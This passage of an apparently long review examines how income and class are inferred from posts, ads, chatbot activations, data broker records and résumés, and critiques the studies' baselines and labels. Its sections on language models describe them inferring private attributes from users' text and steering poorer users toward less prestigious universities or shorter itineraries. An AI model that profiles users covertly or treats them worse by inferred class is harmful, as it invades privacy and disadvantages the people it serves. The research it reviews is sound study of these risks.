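Its headline figure of 84.1% comes from a model with more inputs, including the ratio of posts about crime to officially recorded crime and an index of inequality. The index is calculated from the incomes of nearby neighborhoods, including the one whose income the model is supposed to predict. With the settings the paper describes, the index formula always gives zero, so the researchers must have calculated it some other way. The American data also had about two neighborhoods per ZIP code, both labeled with the same income. Iqbal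 and colleagues do not say they kept these together when they split the data, so a model could have scored well partly by matching test neighborhoods to training neighborhoods in the same ZIP code.

Even a perfect model of this kind would give everyone in a neighborhood the same income. Nextdoor users may also be richer than their neighbors, as the researchers point out, and in the US people in rich areas are more likely to sign up.

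### People who leave too little behind

Matz and colleagues excluded 1,580 people, 38% of those who had passed the study's other checks, because they had fewer than 10 likes or fewer than 500 words of posts. The correlation of 0.43 therefore describes only fairly active users. Levy Abitbol and colleagues could infer a home location for only about 2.5% of the 1.3 million users in their data. The final sample in He and Tsvetkova's study included 3.5 million of the 192 million accounts that followed at least one brand, although many of the excluded accounts were inactive, automated or outside the US.

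The people missing from the data are not always poorer. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that, among users who named their job, those in lower-paid occupations tweeted more. The researchers suggest that these users rely more on Twitter for social contact.

Lee, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Inequality Through the Lens of Self-Disclosure*, found that Twitter users with low, middle and high incomes revealed something personal in almost the same average share of tweets, between 25.3% and 25.7%. They followed 110 American users for a month in 2020 and labeled 6,962 tweets containing words such as "I" or "my", counting opinions and feelings as personal.

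A simple comparison of education levels found no significant difference in the rate. In a regression that adjusted for income, age and other characteristics, the rate was 14 percentage points lower for people with degrees than for people who had not finished high school, but this is weak evidence because only seven people had not finished high school.

Only 1.4% of the tweets revealed the writer's education, and only 2.4% revealed their employment status. Models that estimate socioeconomic status from posts must therefore rely mostly on indirect signs such as topics and style, which people reveal even when they take care not to mention a job or degree.

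### What carries over to other platforms and years

Informal language is linked to lower status on both Facebook and Twitter, and in both English and French. Levy Abitbol and colleagues found more slang, insults and informal abbreviations among users from poorer areas, much as the two English-language studies did. In both Twitter studies, talking about politics was associated with higher status.

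Emotional tone predicts income less consistently across platforms. Posts from richer Nextdoor neighborhoods were more positive, and so were those of higher earners on Facebook. But on Twitter, users in better-paid occupations wrote fewer positive and fewer negative tweets. The relationship a model learns on one platform could therefore be reversed on another.

Whether posts reveal more than connections is also unsettled. Posts were clearly better predictors than likes on Facebook and somewhat better than followed accounts in Culotta and colleagues' study, but followed accounts did slightly better in the study that used random walks. The Facebook comparison may have understated the value of likes, because Matz and colleagues built their compression from a database that ended in 2012, so pages created later could not contribute to the scores.

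Particular pages and brands go out of date fastest. When He and Tsvetkova returned to Facebook's advertising data after two years, the number of brands they could look up had fallen from 328 to 295, because Facebook had changed its search terms and some brands had gone bankrupt. The general method can still work after such changes. Culotta and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with newer Quantcast data.

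Researchers have also lost access to much of the data. About 11% of the accounts in the Twitter occupation dataset had disappeared or become private by the time of the 2018 study, and Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023. Newer systems don't need this training data because they prompt a language model to estimate a person's status from a profile, as in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), or from a collection of personal facts, as in *GraphProfiler* (2026).

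## Language models that profile people without special training

A language model such as GPT-4 can estimate a person's income or education without training on people whose income or education is known. The user gives the model the person's posts and a list of possible answers, and asks it to choose one. In published tests, such models get education right more often than income, and they predict self-reported income poorly. Several of the best scores also come from tests whose labels or baselines make the task look easier than it is.

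### What replaces the training data

Language models learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and in doing so they learn which words, places and habits tend to go with which kinds of people. For example, text about warehouse night shifts mentions hourly pay more often than stock options, so a model can use a post about night shifts as evidence about its author's income. Researchers call this zero-shot inference because the model is given no labeled examples of the task.

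Testing the accuracy of the estimates still requires labels. A model fitted to labeled people also learns how common each answer is among them, whereas a language model used without labels relies on assumptions from its training text, which may not suit the people it profiles.

### Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports the first broad test of this kind of profiling. The researchers gave nine language models 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked the models to guess eight facts about each user. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its answers correct. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income. Larger models were generally more accurate. The researchers estimate that using the models costs a hundredth as much as using human readers.

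Members of the research team inferred these facts from the Reddit users' comments, without confirmation from the users, and kept the labels they were at least "quite certain" about. The scores therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. If both label someone who complains about a landlord as poor, GPT-4's answer counts as correct even when the person is rich.

Only 40 income labels and 115 education labels were certain enough to keep. The income score therefore leaves out more than nine in ten users, most of whom probably revealed too little for a reader to judge. It is also imprecise, because 25 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 47% and 78%. Some of the errors were small, since GPT-4 tended to answer "low income" where the readers had chosen "no income". When it was allowed two answers, one was right 87% of the time.

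Staab and colleagues also tested whether hiding explicit details would protect people. They used a Microsoft tool to mask places, organizations, dates, numbers and sums of money, then had GPT-4 infer income, occupation and three other attributes again. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% where the original comments had made the answer obvious, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% where readers had needed to reason their way to it.

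### Advertisements on Facebook

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could estimate status from the ads a person sees, rather than from posts they chose to publish. Ads carry some information about status because platforms show different groups different ads. The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers shared the ads they saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023 and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The final dataset covered 891 people and 435,314 ad views.

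The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in three steps:

1. The model described each ad in words, including its message, tone, product category and any brands or places it mentioned.
2. They divided each person's ads into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than 389 seconds. The model read the descriptions for one session, guessed six attributes and wrote a short summary of its reasons.
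3. The model read all the summaries for one person and made a final guess.

They compared the final guesses with two baselines drawn mainly from the Australian census. One gives everyone the most common answer in the national population, and the other picks answers at random in proportion to national shares. The last row of the table adds a third baseline, calculated from the published makeup of the sample.

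| Method | Education, accuracy | Education, macro-F1 | Income, exact bracket | Income, average miss in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9% | 0.34 | 9.11% | 2.73 |
| Most common answer in the census | 21.8% | 0.12 | 9.25% | 3.07 |
| Random draws from census shares | 26.6% | 0.24 | 8.32% | 4.06 |
| Most common answer in the sample | about 42% | about 0.20 | about 16% | about 4.1 |

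Gemini was only about three percentage points more accurate on education than answering "bachelor's degree" for everyone, which would have been right about 42% of the time. The result looks like a clear success when compared with the census because the most common answer there is "no degree", whereas 78% of the volunteers who gave their education had a degree.

Gemini's macro-F1 of 0.34 is no more impressive, since picking one of the three education levels at random for each volunteer would score about 0.33. Guesses drawn from the census score only 0.24 because they put most people in the sample's smallest group.

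The problem is clearest for party preference. The national baseline predicts the conservative Coalition for everyone, which was right for only 28 of the 891 volunteers (3%). Gemini was right 39.9% of the time, compared with 37% for guessing Labor for everyone. Employment is a fairer comparison because full-time work was the most common answer in both the census and the sample. Gemini was right about employment 62.0% of the time and the baseline 56.7%.

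Gemini did no better than the census baseline at finding a person's exact income bracket, but its average miss was smaller, at 2.73 brackets instead of 3.07. Guessing the same bracket for everyone could not have done better than about 3.07 in this sample, so the improvement probably reflects a real but weak signal. A miss of three brackets could still place someone who earns A$60,000 a year below A$34,000 or above A$91,000.

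Chen, Tag and colleagues write in their abstract that language models "can accurately reconstruct" private attributes such as education, and later call the accuracy "alarming". These descriptions fit the results for sex and age much better than those for education. Gemini was right about sex 74.9% of the time, and its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. The abstract does not include income among its examples, and they acknowledge in the paper that exact income guesses were no better than the baselines.

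Shuffling the ads within each session made almost no difference to the income and education scores, so the model's limited accuracy came from which ads a person saw. Income estimates improved somewhat with more ads. Estimates from a single session, which held about seven ads on average, were off by an average of 3.17 brackets, so one session was of little or no use for inferring income.

### Comparison with human judges

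Chen, Tag and colleagues also asked six people to judge 100 of the sessions from the ad images. The judges were right about education 33.7% of the time on average, compared with 46% for GPT-5 and 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is narrower in macro-F1, with 0.25 for the judges and 0.27 and 0.31 for the two models. Part of the models' lead may therefore come from predicting the more common education levels more often, which raises accuracy in a highly educated sample.

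The judges chose the right income bracket 8.5% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the twelve brackets would, so they are a weak baseline. The six models chose correctly between 6% and 14% of the time, and all had smaller average errors than the judges.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, were the newest models in the comparison, but the older GPT-4o had the best income scores. With only 100 sessions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. More capable models have come out since, and this comparison did not test whether they can infer more from the same ads.

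### Looking up accounts on X

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* reports a much higher score for status. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, the usernames of 1,384 people who had described their own class in a 2018 survey, and let the models look up the accounts on the web. GPT-4o was right about class 88% of the time and o3 65%.

The survey had five classes, from lower to upper, but the study merged the middle three into one "middle class". Most participants probably belonged to this group, though the study does not report its share. If the share was 90%, answering "middle" for everyone would have been more accurate than GPT-4o.

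The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question and identified the account. For the same users, o3's accuracy ranged from 18% to 65% and GPT-4o's from 76% to 90%. This may be because some versions made the models answer "middle" more often, since rewording a question does not change how much an account reveals about its owner.

A second test used 48 invented accounts, divided equally among low, middle and high status. GPT-4o wrote posts to fit each account's status. In one, a poor girl was pleased with a $2 hoodie from a thrift store, and in another, a rich girl complained that her smoothie had cost $16. X suspended 21 of the accounts before the test. On the remaining 27, GPT-4o identified the correct status 52% of the time and o3 41%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

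These lower scores fit the suspicion that a large middle group inflated the results for real users, but they are weak evidence because so few accounts were left and each had only 30 posts. Tests on the invented accounts also measure whether a model recognizes GPT-4o's stereotypes of rich and poor people, which may be easier or harder than recognizing real people's status.

The models guessed even when an account was suspended and only a name and a profile picture were visible, so an answer does not show that the model had enough information.

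### What a chatbot's internal state reveals

In all these tests, someone asked the model to estimate a person's status. A chatbot may also estimate its own user's status while answering an ordinary question. It converts the conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose its next words. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the user's status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot that outsiders can download and inspect.

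1. They had two language models write 3,000 conversations between a chatbot and imaginary users of lower, middle or upper status, and another 4,500 with users at three levels of education.
2. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", or the same phrase with education, and recorded 5,120 activations at each layer of the chatbot.
3. They used logistic regression, as Malmi and Weber did with phone apps, to learn a weight for each activation. When researchers use this method to read a model's internal state, they call it a linear probe.

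The probe needed labeled examples, but the chatbot had received no special training to recognize status. On new conversations from the same collection, the best probe identified status correctly 97% of the time and education 96% of the time.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models can profile real users. The models that wrote the conversations had instructions to make each user's assigned trait show, so the signs of status were probably much more obvious than in an ordinary chat.

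Chen, Wu and colleagues then built a dashboard that displays the estimates and tried it with 19 volunteers. After six messages, the estimates of age, sex and education were right 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask the volunteers about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check that estimate. They also could not test whether the chatbot distinguishes between levels of education, because all 19 volunteers had college degrees and the top category was correct for everyone.

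### Whether the chatbot uses the estimate

A probe can find information that has no effect on the chatbot's answers, so Chen, Wu and colleagues tested for an effect. They shifted the chatbot's activations toward low or high socioeconomic status and, under each shift, asked it the same 30 questions whose answers might depend on status. GPT-4 matched the two answers to the correct status for 97% of the pairs, and in the same test for education it matched all of them.

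Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. The chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted its activations toward low status, it said that no direct flights were available. When one volunteer set the dashboard to low status, a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days. Another volunteer found that answers became much shorter after the education or status setting was changed.

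This shows that LLaMa2Chat-13B's answers can depend on socioeconomic status when researchers alter its internal state, but not how often they do in normal use. The researchers chose how far to shift the model's activations by testing on other questions, and a user's own words might shift them much less.

A test of normal use would vary only the conversation, without directly altering the model's activations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this for race, sex and age, but not for socioeconomic status. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user and one without, and ended both with a request for five movie recommendations. They compared the recommendations and activations within each pair, using five models.

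Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was white had no significant effect in any. Where the effect was strong, the more the hints in a conversation changed the activations, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. Yan and colleagues could sometimes suppress the effect by removing the relevant pattern from the activations, which often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics.

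The same experiment would be harder to interpret for class, because many hints about class also hint at other traits. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) points out that names convey both race and socioeconomic status. If a chatbot answers two users differently because of their names, the cause could be race, class or both. The paper also found that different kinds of hints about the same group changed models' behavior in different ways.

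Users may not be able to correct a model's wrong inference by stating the facts. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotyped topics led every model it tested to infer a gender that contradicted what users had said about themselves.

### University recommendations when the user states their class

A user can also tell a chatbot about their background, so that it has nothing to infer. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots' answers change with this information. It used requests from 360 imaginary students, covering every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. Each request described the student's financial background as high-class, moderate-class or low-class and asked for three universities with master's programs where the student had "a good chance of acceptance".

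The researchers scored each university from 0 to 1 by its place in the QS world rankings. The top university scored 1, and those ranked below 1,200th or not ranked scored 0. All three models recommended less prestigious universities to students from poorer backgrounds.

| Stated background | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-class | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Moderate-class | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
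| Low-class | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The difference was largest for Mistral. If unranked universities count as 1,200th, its scores correspond to an average rank of about 44th for high-class students and 510th for low-class students.

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping" because it steers poorer students away from top universities that might offer them scholarships. The students asked where they were likely to get in, and the basic request contained no grades, so the models either treated class as a sign of academic ability or considered affordability without being asked to. Students who mention having little money may want cheaper options, but the ranking score doesn't measure cost.

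The experiment does not show that students who never mention money would get different recommendations. The wording was also blunt, since few real students would describe their finances as "low-class". All three models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently.

### Writing styles when class is implied or stated

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested both implied and stated class. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities that discussed poverty, benefits and living cheaply, and from communities that shared hobbies earlier research links to the upper classes, such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text to complete, then compared the completions with the originals on 94 features of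 style, such as word length and pronoun use.

When the models had only the 25-word opening, they adapted their style slightly to the writer's community. Asking them to match the opening's style made little difference. When the request stated that the writer was of lower or upper socioeconomic status, the completions for the two groups differed more, but often in exaggerated or mistaken ways. All four models used shorter words than real writers did for the lower-status communities and longer words for the upper-status ones. Mistral and Qwen also reversed the real difference in how often the two groups used nouns.

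The response to implied class may have been weak because the two groups wrote quite similarly. On one standard measure of reading difficulty, the Reddit posts from lower-status communities were at a US grade level of 7.04 and those from upper-status communities at 7.18. Such a small difference may barely show in a 25-word opening. Bassignana and colleagues tried openings of up to 80 words with one model, Gemma, and saw only minor changes.

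Their labels were also indirect, since posting about saving money or golf doesn't establish how well off someone is. Style is only one way an answer can depend on class. A model could infer a writer's status from the topic and give different advice without imitating how the person writes.

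## Data brokers' profiles: who is covered and who is described correctly

Data brokers are companies that collect information about people from many sources and sell it, often to advertisers. Many sell estimates of income, so they infer status in practice, whereas most research on browsing and social media shows only that such inference is possible. Better-off people are more likely than poorer people to have a broker profile, and their profiles are more likely to be accurate. However, much of the detailed evidence concerns age and sex, because researchers can check those more easily than income.

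### How a broker builds a profile

1. The broker gathers records. Offline sources include voter files, vehicle registries, property deeds, credit files and store loyalty cards. Online, brokers place cookies on many websites and log which ones each browser visits.
2. It works out which records belong to the same person. The United States has no single identity number that brokers can use for this, so they compare names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses.
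3. It fills gaps with estimates. A broker that has seen a browser visit makeup sites may label its user female. One that knows a person's address but not their income can guess from the neighborhood, which has the same weakness as training a model on neighborhood averages.
4. It sells the results, either as ready-made audiences such as "men aged 25 to 35" or as extra columns for a list of names that a customer already has.

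Experian, a large credit bureau and data broker, sold such data through a website until April 2021, for less than a cent to more than 20 cents per person. Each value came with one grade showing whether Experian had matched the person, only the household or only the area, and another showing whether the value was exact or estimated. A buyer who ignored the first grade could assign a lodger the details of the family she rented from.

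The second step is harder for poorer people, as Tucker (2023) argues in *Algorithmic exclusion*. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters, so an address is a poor way to link their records. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, and some people who received a recycled number have found their identity merged with a stranger's. Tucker and Clement (2025), in *Seeing the Unseen*, add that the names of people from minority groups are more likely to be misspelled in records. Much of this is reasoning about what should go wrong, without measurements of how often brokers fail for each reason.

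### No record and a wrong record

A broker can fail a person by having no record of them or by having a wrong one. Coverage is the share of people about whom a source holds any record, and it combines with accuracy as follows:

share described correctly = coverage × accuracy among the people covered

Suppose one data broker has profiles of 90% of a city's residents, and half of those profiles are correct. Another has profiles of only half the residents, but 90% of those are correct. Both brokers describe 45% of residents correctly. The first also describes 45% incorrectly, while the second describes only 5% incorrectly and has no profiles of the other half.

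Tucker calls the failure to make a prediction because of missing data "algorithmic exclusion" and distinguishes it from bias. The models used for browsing histories add up a weight for each site a person visited. Such a model would be biased if its weights were wrong for some group. It would exclude a person with no recorded visits even if its weights were correct, because it would have nothing to add up.

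### Cookies checked against survey answers

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, ran an early test of brokers' accuracy on age, sex and interests. They linked brokers' cookies to members of a survey panel who had stated their age and sex. On average, only 42.3% of the cookies that brokers labeled male were labeled correctly, and the figure ranged from 25.7% to 62.7% across 14 brokers.

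One possible explanation for accuracy worse than a coin flip is that the panel contained more women than men. The researchers took their 50% benchmark from the general online population, but if 42% of a panel is male, labeling people "male" at random is right 42% of the time.

The other explanation is that a cookie identifies a browser, which several people may share. If a husband reads about football on the family computer and his wife uses it to answer the panel's surveys, the broker's "male" label is wrong for her. When this happens often enough, the errors no longer cancel out. Average accuracy was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4% in those without, which fits this explanation, although even the higher figure is only slightly better than chance.

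A very low score can also be informative, because a buyer who reversed every label from the broker that was right 25.7% of the time would have been right 74.3% of the time.

A broker can have high coverage while knowing very little, as the results for age show. Three brokers each apparently put nearly everyone in one ten-year age bracket, assigning more than 32,000 cookies to it when the panel had only about 35,000 members. They were right 18% to 21% of the time, close to the 18% of internet users who belong in each of those brackets.

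Brokers have a financial reason to put people in too many categories, because the more categories a person is in, the more often a broker can sell that person's data. A critic interviewed by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had seen the same individual in one audience of likely Republican donors and another of likely Democratic donors.

### Better-off people have better profiles

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), the central study of how these failures depend on status, covered 15 brokers in five field tests. People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Whether people had a white-collar or blue-collar job often mattered too, as did race and ethnicity, sex and household arrangements. These effects varied by country and between online and offline profiles.

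In slides on the same research, Neumann and Tucker report that brokers' profiles were also more accurate for homeowners and people with more education, especially on demographic facts. They cite a survey in which half of firms bought data on household income and 40% bought data on education.

The 2024 study links successful profiling to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Poorer people tend to leave a narrower digital footprint, which the researchers call a "data desert". Tucker had earlier suspected that brokers often had the data but failed to join it up, because wealth, education and home ownership predicted errors in background facts better than errors in interests. A lack of browsing data should harm estimates of interests most. Both problems may occur, and they need different remedies, since collecting more data doesn't help a broker that cannot tell whose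 data it is.

In the 2024 study, differences between brokers, including their methods, affected who had a profile but explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Brokers can still score very differently, as they did in 2019, because their partners reach different kinds of people. A broker whose partners reach mostly affluent people can score well without having a better method. A company that switches brokers may therefore get data on more people without getting more accurate data on the same people.

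### A direct check of income and wealth

Until October 2018, Facebook let advertisers choose audiences using facts supplied by data brokers. In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) used Facebook's audience counts to measure the brokers' coverage. Brokers had supplied at least one fact about 90% of the 210 million American users whom advertisers could reach, and an income estimate for 77%. The researchers also asked people directly about the brokers' financial data on them.

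Coverage was lower in poor counties. Acxiom, a large marketing broker, covered at least 80% of users in 64% of all US counties but only 14% of the poorest tenth.

To check the brokers' accuracy, the researchers ran a separate ad for each of 507 facts and recorded which ads each volunteer saw. If a volunteer saw the ad aimed at people with a certain net worth, a broker must have put that person in that category. The researchers then asked 183 volunteers to rate the accuracy of the facts brokers had assigned to them.

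Volunteers rated 47% of the facts about income, net worth and liquid assets "not at all accurate" and 26% "completely accurate". With only 53 ratings, the true share of completely wrong facts could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 61%. Some errors were small, but others were very large, as when one broker listed an unemployed student as a top executive.

These volunteers were also younger than the population, with 82% under 45. Brokers tend to know less about young people, so the error rate for all adults may be lower.

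### Experian and North Carolina's voters

*Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, by Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, gives the most detailed figures on race. North Carolina publishes its voters' names, addresses, ages and self-reported race. The researchers drew 8,930 voters from each of four groups, with the same mix of ages in each, and sent the 35,720 names and addresses to Experian. They paid about $518 for the voters' birth years and compared them with the state's records.

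A voter counted as matched only if Experian claimed to have found that exact person, and an age counted as correct only if Experian called it exact and it was within a year of the voter's true age. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | No match | Matched, age wrong or only estimated | Correct age | Correct among matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% | 79% |
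| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% | 75% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 23% | 51% | 69% |

Experian was worse at finding Hispanic voters than white voters, and worse at giving their exact age. When the researchers also counted estimated ages that turned out to be right, the share with a correct age rose to 71% for white voters and 62% for Hispanic voters. About 11% of each group still had a wrong age, so the whole remaining gap comes from people whom Experian could not match. Counting only exact ages is still relevant to identity checks, which may need an exact date of birth.

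The test covers birth year, not income. Income estimates are probably less accurate, because income changes and is usually private, while birth year is fixed and appears in many official records. This experiment cannot show how much less accurate they are, or whether the gap between groups would be the same.

Accuracy also varied somewhat with poverty, which Kaplan and colleagues measured by the poverty rate in each voter's ZIP code because they had no data on individual incomes. Experian had the correct age for 67% of white voters in the least poor fifth of areas and 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest fifth. Age mattered more, perhaps because young adults have had little time to build up a credit history. Experian had the correct age for 80% of white voters over 57 and 32% of Hispanic voters under 26.

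### An odds ratio is not a change in risk

To separate these factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether a voter's record was missing or wrong. For a white man of average age in an area with average poverty, the probability was 40%. The odds were 82.6% higher for a Hispanic man of the same age in a similar area, though the researchers describe this as an increase in probability.

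odds for the white man = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

odds for the Hispanic man = 0.67 × 1.826 = 1.22

probability for the Hispanic man = 1.22 / 2.22 = 0.55

The risk therefore rises from 40% to about 55%, an increase of a little over a third. An 83% increase would have raised it to 73%. The raw figures are consistent with the smaller increase, since 49% of Hispanic voters had a missing or wrong record, compared with 36% of white voters, which is also a relative difference of about a third.

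With the same correction, moving the white man to an area with a poverty rate 7.3 percentage points higher raises his risk only from 40% to about 42%. However, a ZIP code's poverty rate is a crude measure of one person's finances, so the effect of a person's own poverty could be considerably larger.

The sample may also make Experian look better than it is. Everyone in it was an active registered voter, and brokers use voter files as a source. Kaplan and colleagues note that people of lower socioeconomic status are less likely to register, so the test left out many of the people who would be hardest for a broker to identify.

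### Recent evidence from address histories

The same pattern appears in a dataset that many researchers use to study where Americans move. Infutor, a data company, combines voter files, property deeds, credit files and phone books into address histories. In *Inferring fine-grained migration patterns across the United States*, Agostini, Young and colleagues (2025) compared Infutor's records for 2010 to 2019 with census figures. Infutor had active records for about 231 million people in an average year, while the population grew from 309 million to 328 million. Some of the shortfall is probably children, who rarely own property or have credit files.

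Agostini and colleagues scaled Infutor's records up to the national total. They found that white, older, rural and home-owning people were overrepresented, while people who were Black, Asian, Hispanic, younger, renting or below the poverty line were underrepresented.

These bias estimates are based on the makeup of small areas, without data on the race or income of each person in the file. If half of an area's residents rent, the method counts half of the people Infutor lists there as renters. The true bias could be larger, because the method cannot detect when Infutor lists homeowners but misses renters in the same area.

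The researchers then adjusted the number of moves between areas to match the census, which removed almost all of the measured bias. This makes the data much better for studying migration, but it doesn't help someone missing from the file when a landlord or lender looks them up, because the adjustment only gives more weight to people in the file who live in similar places.

### When a missing profile helps and when it hurts

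Being missing can protect people, because a person without a profile is harder to watch or target with advertisements. Tucker writes that unusual naming practices and frequent moves made Roma and Sinti harder for the Nazis to identify, which saved many lives. She also notes that people at high risk of illness might find it easier to get health insurance if insurers could not predict their risk.

People missing from a broker's data can also be denied services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people could not get vaccinated because an identity check that relied on Experian's data failed. Kaplan and colleagues tested a marketing service and had no access to the identity service, but they think it plausible that both use the same underlying data.

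Other losses are harder to notice. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, gives the hypothetical example of a credit model that requires five years of formal income history. The model could not assess someone who works informally, so it would not reject them, and a fairness audit that compares approval rates among the people assessed would miss them. People who never receive an offer because no broker lists them are unlikely to find out.

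A person whose profile contains an error is still tracked and targeted, and may also fail an identity check or miss an offer because of the error.

Neumann and Tucker reach what they call a provocative conclusion, that privacy is a rich person's concern and that inaccurate data may matter more to people with low incomes. In *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data*, Madden, Gilman and colleagues argue instead that collecting and analyzing data exposes poor Americans to a range of harms. The coverage figures also give reason to doubt that being overlooked protects many poor people. Experian matched 73% of Hispanic voters, the group it covered worst, so most of them had a profile, and many of those profiles contained errors.

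Tucker and Clement point out that a national identity number would make records much easier to match, which could help people without a credit history get loans. But it would also make a person's medical records, voter registration and purchases easier to link, which would threaten privacy more seriously and give hackers a more valuable target. An organization can sometimes avoid this trade-off by dropping the identity check. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the vaccination problem ended when people could get the vaccine regardless of identity.

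## Class signals in résumés and what screening models do with them

Résumés rarely mention family income, but they contain clues to it, and employers responded to those clues in an experiment with American law firms. Language models can infer ethnicity and sex from résumés without names, and some give slightly different scores to graduates of different kinds of university. Few experiments have varied class background itself. In one such experiment on college admissions, small models favored applicants from poorer families.

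### The clues in a résumé

A résumé has the applicant's name at the top and contains the kind of clues about class that a data broker has to piece together from many sources.

| Clue | How it can point to class | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| University | Students from richer families are more likely to attend selective ones | Some poorer students get in too |
| Scholarships | An award for financial need shows that the family had little money | An award for merit alone is weak evidence either way |
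| Unpaid internships | Someone else probably paid the rent | Some students borrow or work nights |
| Sports and hobbies | Sailing and polo are expensive, and people often start them as children | Some schools and clubs pay the costs |
| Address | Neighborhoods differ in average income | A lodger in a rich area may be poor |
| Languages | A language from home can indicate migration or ethnicity, which are related to income | A second language can also come from an expensive year abroad |
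| Gaps | People in insecure jobs are more often out of work | Richer people take time off to travel or study |

Most of these clues concern class background, although a current address mainly reflects present status. Each is weak on its own, but a reader can combine them. Some clues overlap, as visits to related websites do, so having rowed for an expensive private school counts as one clue about money rather than two.

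Even achievements that seem to reflect effort are related to income. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 6 million US college applications in which richer applicants reported more leadership positions and awards in their extracurricular activities.

The experiments below varied schools, activities, languages and neighborhoods, but not unpaid internships or employment gaps.

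### How law firms responded

The best-known evidence on human employers comes from Rivera and Tilcsik's *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty* (2016). They sent applications from fictional candidates to 316 offices of large American law firms for summer positions, which often lead to permanent jobs. All the candidates had the same academic record and work experience, but they differed in sex and in clues to class, such as an interest in sailing and polo or in pick-up soccer and country music. *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, published in *Contexts*, reports the share of applications that led to interview invitations.

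| Clues to class | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Higher class | 16% | 4% |
| Lower class | 1% | 6% |

Each office received one résumé, so each version went to about 79 offices. The percentages correspond to roughly 13 invitations for the higher-class man, 1 for the lower-class man, 3 for the higher-class woman and 5 for the lower-class woman. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 and 1, but it could easily explain the difference between 3 and 5. The experiment is good evidence that signals of higher class helped men, but it doesn't clearly show that they helped or hurt women.

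An experiment that varied only class or only sex would not have shown this. Averaged over both sexes, the success rate was 10% for higher-class applicants and 3.5% for lower-class applicants, which wrongly suggests that women also benefit from a privileged background.

Rivera and Tilcsik also surveyed 210 lawyers, who gave the higher-class man the best ratings, and interviewed 20 attorneys involved in hiring. The attorneys thought higher-class applicants of either sex would fit in with the firm and its clients. But they worried that higher-class women would leave work to raise children, even though the résumés indicated that the applicants were single and childless. They expected lower-class women to have large student debts and therefore to be committed to the job.

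These interviews suggest a reason for the results, but the attorneys interviewed may not have been the ones who turned down the fictional applicants. Elite law firms may also care about class more than most employers do, because their clients are often rich. As Contexts points out, class is not a protected status in US employment law.

### What models can recover without a name

Many employers remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. This works only if readers can't use the rest of the document to infer what the name would have revealed. Recoverability measures how well someone can guess an attribute from a document that no longer mentions it.

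In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how well ethnicity and sex could be recovered from résumés in Singapore. They did not test class, although hobbies and languages can be clues to it.

1. They collected 100 job descriptions and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each. Every candidate had small weaknesses, so that extra details could raise a score as well as lower it.
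2. They made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The details matched one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two sexes. This gave 4,100 résumés in total.
3. They asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex. Separately, they asked 18 models to judge how well the candidates suited the jobs.

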